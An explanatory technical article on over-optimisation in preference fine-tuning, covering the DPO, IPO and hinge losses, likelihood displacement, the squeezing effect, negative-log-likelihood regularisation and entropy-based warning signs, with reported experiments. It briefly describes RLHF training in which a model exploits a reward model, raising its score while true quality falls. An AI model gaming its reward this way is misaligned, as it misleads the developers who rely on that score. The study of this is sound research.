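# Adaptive regularisation against over-optimisation in preference fine-tuning: dropout, noise and entropy penalties, and what they cost

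## What is preference fine-tuning, and how can it be pushed too far?

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has judged better. The training makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. This stage usually follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Past a certain point, further preference training makes the model's outputs worse even though the training loss keeps falling.

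### Probabilities, preference pairs and the reference model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network computes a score, or logit, $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, $\pi_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the result is the next-token distribution. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of the tokens before it:

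$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

These products are tiny for all but the shortest responses, so researchers use their natural logarithms, called log-probabilities. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. Lowering the log-probability by 1 divides the probability by about 2.7.

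A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). The data are on-policy if the responses are sampled from the model in training, and off-policy if they come from other models, people or an old dataset. Before training starts, developers also freeze a copy of the model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure drift against it.

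### From reward maximisation to the DPO loss

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single classification-style loss can replace both steps. Their derivation begins with the usual RLHF objective for a reward function $r$:

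$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses, so the second term is a penalty on drift. For any fixed reward this problem has an exact solution, in which the best model reweights the reference model by the exponentiated reward:

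$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, far too many to compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left(\log Z(x) + \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Only the difference of two rewards enters. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it cancels, and fitting the language model to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

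$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)\right], \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The margin $\Delta$ measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference model does.

The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from its reference. In the exact solution, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the reference model's odds of the better response over the other by $e^{1/\beta}$. That is a factor of 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, so a small $\beta$ permits a very different model. During training, the gradient on each pair raises $\log\pi(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi(y_l \mid x)$ with a common weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. This weight shrinks as the margin $\Delta$ grows,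 and when Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model could degenerate. But the weight is never zero at a finite margin, so DPO keeps pushing to widen the margin.

Two rival losses do have such a point. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic curve with a square, which Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, write as

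$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The constant $\tau$ fixes a target margin of $1/(2\tau)$, and a pair that overshoots the target gets pulled back. The hinge loss comes from a method called SLiC-HF, or SLiC for short. In the form that Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use, it is

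$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; \gamma - \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The hinge loss is zero once the preferred response leads by at least $\gamma$, which is set to 1. Like DPO and IPO, it depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so both can fall together without raising the loss. Users of the hinge loss therefore normally add a second term that keeps good responses likely.

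### Token entropy and top-k mass

Two summary numbers describe the shape of a next-token distribution. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Top-k mass is the total probability of the k most likely tokens. Researchers can compute entropy over the whole vocabulary or over only the top k tokens, whose probabilities they first rescale to sum to one. The two methods give different values.

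In a vocabulary of five tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625, the entropy is 1.875 bits, against a maximum of 2.32. The top-3 mass is 0.875, and the entropy over the top three tokens is 1.38 bits, against a maximum of 1.58. If the first token rises to 0.75 and the other four have 0.0625 each, the top-3 mass is still 0.875, but the top-3 entropy drops to 0.73 bits. In a larger vocabulary, the top three tokens could instead fall to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, with the remaining 0.3 spread over hundreds of unlikely tokens. The top-3 entropy then stays at 1.38 bits, because the ratios have not changed, while the top-3 mass falls to 0.7. A developer therefore needs both numbers to detect both kinds of change.

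Shi and colleagues compute entropy over the top ten tokens using base-2 logarithms, so the maximum is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. A footnote in their paper gives the maximum as 1, which would be correct for a rescaled entropy but not for the formula they print.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation happens when the training objective keeps improving while the quality it is meant to represent gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it for RLHF in 2023, and found that the reward model's score climbed while true quality levelled off or fell. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that it would also over-optimise.

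Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 then judged how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset. Under all three losses, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. With a small penalty on this divergence, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of their first pass through the data and then got worse.

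The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO, whose fixed target margin seems to have limited the drift. Under DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate, so these usual statistics gave no useful warning. The results date from 2024 and come from models that are small by present standards, with another model as the judge. The experimenters lacked the computing power to test larger models, but they saw similar trends with a Gemma 2 model and on a dialogue dataset.

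Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the finite set of preference pairs, which many different models can fit equally well. Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible responses. One annotator prefers the first response to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. Any model that treats those two equally minimises the DPO loss. This includes a model that gives each of them half the probability, but also one that puts almost all the probability on the third response, which no annotator has rated. Real preference data cover a minute fraction of all possible responses, so many solutions can favour unrated ones in this way.

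### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss on a pair can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gives both responses a log-probability of −10, and after some training the preferred response is at −14 and the rejected one at −24. The gap between them has grown from 0 to 10, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. But the preferred response is now $e^4$, or about 55, times less likely than before. The loss would be exactly the same if the preferred response had risen to −6 and the rejected one had fallen to −16.

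During training, the probability of the preferred response can fall even as the margin grows. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement, though several groups had already reported it. It is not harmful in itself, and experiments by Rafailov and colleagues (2024) suggest that some of it is necessary. When the reference model has just learned to imitate the preferred responses, any movement away from it tends to lower their probability. In the experiments, win rates rose at first as this happened and fell only later. Whether displacement does harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

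Earlier work had attributed the fall in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, the interaction of many training examples, or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs, but the tokens that became more likely were harmless spelling variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and one of the largest increases was for "Yes", the opposite of the intended answer.

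This happens because of how the network represents tokens. Each token has a vector, called its unembedding, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the network's internal state. Training on the pair moves the state in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Every other token's logit rises or falls depending on how well its own vector aligns with that difference. If the preferred and rejected tokens are near-synonyms, most of what their vectors share cancels. The remaining direction can have little to do with the preferred token's meaning, and the logits of tokens whose vectors align with it rise.

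For longer responses, the similarity of the model's internal states matters too. Razin and colleagues measured this for each pair with a score called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). They sum the internal states over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They then used the score to select subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained models on them. Training on higher-scoring subsets lowered the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on the lowest-scoring subsets raised it. Edit distance, an older measure of how similar two responses are, did not predict these changes.

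The most worrying result concerns safety training. The same group used DPO to try to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. They sampled two responses per prompt from the model being trained, and for over 70% of the prompts both were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. No compliant response was ranked above a refusal in any pair. Some pairs contained two compliant responses, ranked by a reward model, and these contributed to the drop, but refusal rates also fell when the group trained only on pairs of two refusals. However, DPO has improved general instruction-following in many published models, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often benign there.

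### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, approached the same question from the softmax function and found a second route by which probability goes astray. Consider one next-token distribution and a gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of a rejected token. The step changes the logits as follows:

$$\Delta z_{\text{rejected}} = -\eta\,(1 - \pi_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,\pi_i \;\text{ for every other token } i$$

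Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most probable of these tokens gets the largest boost. Once the softmax converts the logits to probabilities that sum to one, the less probable ones can end up with lower probabilities than before. The table shows this for four tokens and a deliberately large step of $\eta = 1$.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
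|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.750 | 0.846 | 0.664 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.130 | 0.278 |
| C | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

D has a probability of only 1%, but pushing it down raises A by almost ten percentage points. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, which the step did not target. This is the squeezing effect, in which pushing down a rejected response concentrates probability on the token that is already most likely. Pushing down A instead spreads its probability over all the others. Ren and Sutherland state that, in the one-token case, the rejected token's probability is guaranteed to fall and that of the most likely remaining token is guaranteed to rise. They add that squeezing generally gets worse the more peaked the distribution is and the less likely the rejected token was to begin with.

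That second tendency matters for the choice of data. The model often assigns little probability to off-policy rejected responses, which is the D case. On-policy ones are sampled from the model itself and are closer to the A case, which may partly explain why on-policy DPO tends to do better.

The table leaves out the upward push on the preferred response. If both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, the two pushes act on the same distribution and the $\eta\,\pi_i$ terms cancel, so this pure form of squeezing cannot account for the "No" and "Never" experiment. That result must come from the geometry of the unembeddings. In longer responses, the tokens soon have different contexts, so the terms no longer cancel completely. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the full case is more complicated than their one-token analysis, and they used experiments to check it.

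Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences, all of which fell. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the preferred response. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, or passes through the data, faster than the log-probability of the preferred response had risen under SFT. The most likely tokens need not make up a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training. But eight epochs is a long run, and the 2024 scaling experiments used only one, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to what happens in a typical training job.

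If squeezing is worst when the rejected response is improbable, making that response more probable beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by training one model on both the preferred and the rejected responses during SFT, then running ordinary DPO. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than the standard one, winning 47% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge, which supports the causal explanation.

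Later work, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), often treats displacement and squeezing as one phenomenon, though strictly squeezing is one cause of displacement. That paper also attributes the problem to the downward push, whose errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss surface curves most sharply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes it to rejected responses that the model can already tell apart easily. Their loss is small, but the gradient they contribute can remain large and noisy. Removing the downward push altogether might also be unwise, because *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports signs that it helps DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning, particularly late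 in training.

A common safeguard is to add the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response to the training loss with a fixed weight (the NLL term). Shi and colleagues proposed replacing this term with regularisation that adapts to the entropy and top-k mass of the next-token distribution. The regularisation can be dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), noise, or an explicit penalty that keeps both quantities from falling too far.

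## What does a fixed negative log-likelihood term protect, and what does it miss?

A developer who wants DPO to widen the margin without making the preferred response less likely can add that response's negative log-likelihood to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{NLL}}, \qquad L_{\text{NLL}} = -\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

The developer chooses the weight $\lambda$ before training and normally keeps it fixed. Because $L_{\text{NLL}}$ is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, many papers call it an SFT term. Some implementations divide it by the number of tokens in the response to get a per-token average.

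### The gradient

Take one position in the preferred response, where the model gives the preferred token a probability of $\pi_w$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the NLL term changes the logits as follows:

$$\Delta z_w = +\eta\lambda\,(1 - \pi_w), \qquad \Delta z_i = -\eta\lambda\,\pi_i \;\text{ for every other token } i$$

The term pushes up the probability of the preferred token, the reverse of the downward step that causes squeezing. The push is $0.99\,\eta\lambda$ when that probability is 0.01, $0.5\,\eta\lambda$ when it is 0.5, and $0.01\,\eta\lambda$ when it is 0.99. So although the coefficient is constant, the term acts most strongly on preferred tokens that the model gives very low probability.

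The NLL term's push on the preferred token depends only on $\pi_w$, not on how the model spreads the remaining probability. Suppose the preferred token has a probability of 0.5 in two distributions. In the first, one other token has the remaining half, and the entropy over the whole vocabulary is 1 bit. In the second, 64 tokens share the remaining half equally, and the entropy is 4 bits. The NLL is 0.69 in both cases, and the preferred token gets the same push. The loss reaches its minimum only when that token has all the probability and the entropy is zero.

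For whole responses, the direction in which training moves the model is

$$-\nabla L = (w + \lambda)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - w\,\nabla\log\pi(y_l \mid x), \qquad w = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

In plain DPO, the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the rejected one have the same weight $w$. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, point out that changing $\beta$ only rescales this gradient for each pair, whereas the NLL term changes its direction. This term strengthens only the upward push. As the margin grows, $w$ shrinks towards zero but the NLL term's weight $\lambda$ stays fixed, so late in training the model mostly imitates the preferred responses.

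The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on whether the NLL is averaged or summed over the response's tokens. At the start of training the margin is zero, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO weight $w$ is 0.05. With $\lambda = 1$, an NLL averaged over a 200-token response adds 0.005 to the upward push, a tenth of DPO's contribution, while a summed NLL adds 1, twenty times DPO's contribution. Comparing published values of $\lambda$ therefore requires knowing which version the developers used.

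### A theoretical argument for imitation

Liu and colleagues derived the NLL term from a worst-case argument. Because the preference pairs leave the reward of unrated responses uncertain, they look for the model that does best against an adversarial reward function, which has to fit the recorded preferences but otherwise gives the model's own responses as little reward as possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \; \left\{ \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right] + L_{\text{pref}}(r) \right\}$$

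Here $y$ comes from the model, $y_0$ comes from a baseline distribution, $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the preference pairs, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of pessimism. The baseline is needed because preferences reveal only differences in reward.

Under certain conditions on the set of reward functions, the maximisation and the minimisation can change places. The inner problem is then the ordinary RLHF problem, whose exact solution has the value $\beta\log Z(x)$. Writing the reward in terms of the model, as in the derivation of DPO, cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

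$$L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(y_0 \mid x)\right]$$

If the baseline responses are the preferred responses in the dataset, the second part is the NLL term with $\lambda = \alpha\beta$. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

Rafailov and colleagues used a three-response example to show that DPO can leave probability on a response that no annotator has rated. In a similar example from Liu and colleagues, where the only recorded preference is for *a* over *b*, the NLL term prevents this by putting all the probability on *a*. But it would also put all the probability on *a* if the dataset had omitted an equally good response.

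The accompanying theorem compares the trained model with any other model whose responses the dataset covers well. Its bound on the gap in expected reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of preference pairs. The bound also contains a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 22,000 for $R = 5$, so the theorem is more informative about the rate of improvement than about how many pairs a developer needs. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. It considers only expected reward, so a model that always gives the same good answer can do as well by this standard as one that gives many different good answers.

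In the theorem, the weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the dataset grows, so the theorem does not support using one weight for all datasets. It sets both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, where $N$ is the number of pairs. This makes $\lambda$ roughly proportional to $1/N$.

### Evidence from reasoning tasks

The best-known experiment is in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, and paired solutions that reached the correct answer with ones that did not. They trained the model on these pairs, then used the new model to generate the next round's data. They averaged the NLL over the response's tokens, tried weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in the first round, and settled on 1, with $\beta = 0.1$.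 They also tested the method on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). The table gives accuracy in per cent after one round.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the preferred responses, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
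| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, the log-probability of the preferred solutions fell under plain DPO and rose with the NLL term, while the margin grew in both cases. Running SFT first did not have the same benefit, so the model seems to need training that raises this probability during preference training, not just before it. SFT alone raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, presumably because the two look much alike. Combining the DPO and NLL losses corrected both problems. After three further rounds, GSM8K accuracy reached 81.6%.

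The benefit varies between tasks. On MATH, the combined loss beat simple imitation by less than a point, and on ARC-Challenge, plain DPO already achieved most of the gain. All three tasks have one correct final answer, so concentrating probability on successful solutions does little harm. Pang and colleagues say they do not know how the method would perform on general instructions without a clear best answer. They also note that their pairs came mostly from the model itself, and that the term may be unnecessary for responses from other models.

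Meta and NVIDIA both adopted the term in 2024. Meta used a weight of 0.2 for Llama 3, citing Pang and colleagues. NVIDIA searched weights between 0.00001 and 0.001 in the DPO stage for Nemotron-4 340B. It says it included the term partly because its preference data were off-policy, a case that Pang and colleagues left open.

Open recipes since then have differed. Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) uses length-normalised DPO without an NLL term. SmolLM3 (Hugging Face, 2025) uses anchored preference optimisation, a variant of DPO with its own constraints on how far the likelihoods can drift. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, still describes the NLL term as a common practical choice.

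### DPO-Positive

The NLL term keeps pushing even when the preferred response is already more likely than it was at the start. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), applies a correction only when the preferred response falls below its probability under the reference model:

$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\Delta - \kappa\max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)\right)\right]$$

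The constant $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, plain DPO gave a loss of 0.31 whether the preferred response's log-probability fell from −10 to −14 or rose to −6. With $\kappa = 5$, DPO-Positive still gives 0.31 after the rise, but after the fall the penalty is 20 and the loss is 1.31. While the preferred response's log-probability is below its reference value, the loss pushes it up $1+\kappa$ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected response's log-probability down. Above the reference value, the loss is the same as in plain DPO.

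DPO-Positive thus responds to the state of the model, whereas a plain NLL term does so only because its gradient fades. But the DPO-Positive penalty depends on the probability of the whole response, so some tokens can become much less likely without triggering it if others become more likely. The floor also offers little protection if the reference model gives an off-policy response a very low probability. Like the NLL term, the penalty takes no account of how the model spreads probability over alternatives.

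### Choosing the weight

For general instruction-following, the best weight may be small. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The best weight was $\lambda = 0.03$, with a win rate of 26.1% after a statistical correction for answer length, against 24.3% for plain DPO. Without the correction, both had a win rate of 21.9%.

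This is a weak result in favour of the term. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a difference of 1.8 points could be sampling noise, and the unchanged raw win rate suggests that the answers may just have become shorter. The share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the preferred response the higher probability also barely moved, from 55.9% to 56.3%. Yuan and colleagues were testing the term as a rival to their own method, which ignores the reference model on pairs where that model favours the rejected response. Without its optional extras, their method had a length-corrected win rate of 28.8%. Yuan and colleagues do not give scores for the other four weights, so it is unclear how quickly performance declines on either side of 0.03.

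They stopped at 0.5 because the weighted NLL was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss always starts at $\log 2$, or 0.69, which implies an unweighted NLL of about 1.4. That is plausible as an average per token but far too small as a sum over a long response. The paper's formula shows a sum, but they seem to have used the average in their experiments, as Pang and colleagues did. If so, the two groups' preferred weights differ by a factor of about 30. The tasks may explain part of this difference, since one group trained on problems with a checkable answer and the other on open-ended requests. $\beta$ also matters, because a smaller $\beta$ weakens the DPO gradient.

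### A flat reward and a 30-point loss

Yuan, an independent researcher, tracked a model's other abilities while an NLL term kept the preferred responses from becoming less likely. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, which had already learned several tasks involving company filings through SFT. Yuan trained small added matrices equal to 0.034% of its parameters, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, and averaged every log-probability over the response's tokens. At the start of training in this setup, the NLL term pushes the log-probability of the preferred responses up twice as hard as DPO does, whatever the length of the response.

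Yuan trained on 549 of 647 preference pairs. In 447 of the 647, the preferred response was a long analytical answer and the rejected one was a shortened copy without its numbers, dates and section references. The other 200 contrasted a correct software call with one that named the wrong tool. Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 items each. The extraction task required a company's ticker symbol, a section and a filing date, the JSON task required a structured call to a tool, and the routing task required one of five fixed labels. The preference data directly covered only the JSON task.

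Yuan used equivalence tests, which count an ability as preserved only if the evidence rules out a change of more than 5 points. Some studies report only that a drop was not statistically significant, which may just mean that the test was too small to detect it. Yuan required the 90% confidence interval to lie inside the 5-point range both across training runs and across test items. At least seven of the eight runs, which differed only in their random seed, also had to stay within that range individually. Yuan fixed the analysis plan after a pilot on two of the seeds and before running the other six, although no outside party verified the dates. Those six runs alone give the same verdicts.

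| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Change (points) | Verdict | Change in log-probability of the correct output, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | Equivalent | −0.15 |
| JSON calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | Equivalence not shown | −1.04 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | Not equivalent | −1.47 |

The JSON task narrowly failed because one confidence interval extended to −5.31. Most of its errors were wrong ticker symbols, in the only part of the call the model writes freely. Routing got worse in all eight runs, and final accuracy ranged from 49% to 77%.

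Routing accuracy had dropped by almost 9 points after 20 of the 180 training steps, and it fell fastest as the margin, averaged per token and multiplied by $\beta$, grew from 1 to 3. At that point almost 20% of the outputs were plausible but invalid labels that the model had built from words in the query, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. These later became less common, but the share of valid but wrong labels rose from 15% at step 20 to 26% at the end. The timing could partly reflect the learning rate, which started at its full value.

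Meanwhile the preferred responses' average log-probability per token hardly changed, ending 0.05 above the reference model's. The rejected responses' average ended 14.2 below the reference model's, so at least 96% of the margin came from the rejected responses. Those figures apply to the model at the 4-bit precision used in training. When Yuan attached the same trained matrices to the original 16-bit model, the final margin was less than half as large, though the preferred responses' log-probability was still close to its starting value. A developer who monitored only the preferred responses would have seen nothing wrong at either precision.

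The correct routing labels became much less likely, even though the NLL term kept the probability of the preferred responses steady. The labels' log-probability fell by an average of 1.47 per token, which left each token with about 23% of its earlier probability. The NLL term applies only to responses in the preference data, which did not include the routing labels. This cannot be the whole explanation, since extraction had no preference data either and its performance held up, perhaps because its outputs share company names and filing sections with the training pairs.

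Yuan had no run without the NLL term, so the study does not show what caused the damage or whether the term reduced it. The downward push on rejected responses could have caused it. So could the upward push on preferred responses, from DPO or from the NLL term itself, since repeated training on answers of about 200 words could weaken the habit of replying with a single label. With one small model, synthetic pairs and three tasks, the study shows only that severe damage can occur elsewhere while the likelihood of preferred responses stays steady.

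### One weight for every pair and every token

How large $\lambda$ must be to prevent likelihood displacement depends on the pair. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. To first order, a small gradient step on a single pair changes the preferred response's log-probability by

$$\eta\left[(w + \lambda)\,\|g_w\|^2 - w\; g_w \cdot g_l\right]$$

The preferred response becomes more likely only if

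$$\lambda > w\left(\frac{g_w \cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2} - 1\right)$$

If the responses differ enough that the ratio is below 1, plain DPO already raises the probability of the preferred one and the term is unnecessary. If the ratio is 3 and $w$ is 0.05, $\lambda$ must exceed 0.1. The CHES score of Razin and colleagues has a similar form to this ratio, but uses the model's internal states in place of gradients. The required $\lambda$ also falls during training, because $w$ falls as the margin grows. A fixed weight high enough for the most similar pairs early on will be higher than necessary for most other pairs, and for the same pairs later.

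Setting the weight $\lambda$ on the negative log-likelihood term too high does little harm where only one continuation is right, as in the last line of a calculation. It can do more harm where hundreds of words would be acceptable, as at the start of a story. There, the term pushes the model towards the one word recorded in the dataset, unless the dataset contains several preferred responses to the same prompt. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces this pressure but also weakens the protection of improbable tokens in every other response. No value of $\lambda$ acts directly on contexts that occur only in rejected responses, so squeezing can continue there.

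A developer can tune $\lambda$ to keep the recorded responses likely on average, but cannot use it to set how broad the next-token distribution is. Shi and colleagues looked for signs of over-optimisation in that distribution by measuring its entropy and top-k mass in models trained with different NLL weights.

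## Can token entropy and top-k mass show that training has gone too far?

In October 2024, Shi and colleagues examined how likely preferred responses should be by the end of training, and proposed two signs that their likelihood has fallen too far. The first is that token entropy over the ten most likely tokens rises and then starts to fall. The second is that the total probability of those ten tokens, or top-10 mass, shrinks while this entropy keeps rising. Both signs appeared in training runs whose outputs got worse, though the second appeared in far fewer runs.

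### The experiment

Shi and colleagues trained two instruction-following models from Cohere's Command R family, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Shi was an intern at the company, and the other four authors worked there. The training data were UltraFeedback, with 62,600 pairs for training and 647 for evaluation, and a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs that includes conversations in several languages, code, safety examples and tool use.

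They compared DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, with six settings of each. For DPO they varied $\beta$ and for IPO $\tau$. For the hinge loss they varied the weight $\alpha$ on a second term, which keeps the preferred response likely:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \log\left(1 + e^{1-u}\right), \qquad u = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}$$

This term pushes up the preferred response's log-probability with a weight of $\alpha\,\sigma(1-u)$. The weight is $0.73\alpha$ at the start of training, $0.88\alpha$ once the log-probability has fallen by 1, and $0.5\alpha$ once it has risen by 1. The push gets stronger as the response becomes less likely and weaker as it becomes more likely, but never reaches zero. They averaged log-probabilities over the response's tokens with the hinge loss, but summed them with DPO and IPO.

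No run went beyond one pass through the data, which on UltraFeedback takes about 1,950 steps of 32 pairs. To measure quality, they had each model answer 433 prompts. A reward model then scored the answer ($r_v$) and a competing model's answer to the same prompt ($r_c$), and they computed the win probability:

$$P_{\text{win}} = \sigma(r_v - r_c)$$

Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. The main competitor was GPT-3.5-Turbo, and comparisons with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two Llama 3 models gave similar results. The reward model ranked first on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, but it is a stand-in for human judgement. Cohere has not published this model or the prompts, so outsiders cannot repeat the evaluation exactly.

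### Middling likelihood works best

On both datasets and at both model sizes, the checkpoints (saved states of the model during training) with the best win probability tended to have middling values, rather than the highest, for both the likelihood of preferred responses and the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected responses. Under DPO and IPO, the runs with excessively wide gaps deteriorated on UltraFeedback after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the data.

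A quadratic curve fit the relation between likelihood and win probability better than a straight line, with about 24% less error for the smaller model and 26% less for the larger. This is weak evidence on its own, because adding a parameter never worsens the fit and checkpoints from the same run are not independent. The position of the best checkpoints is more convincing. Answer length does not seem to explain the pattern, since its correlation with likelihood was −0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger, neither statistically significant.

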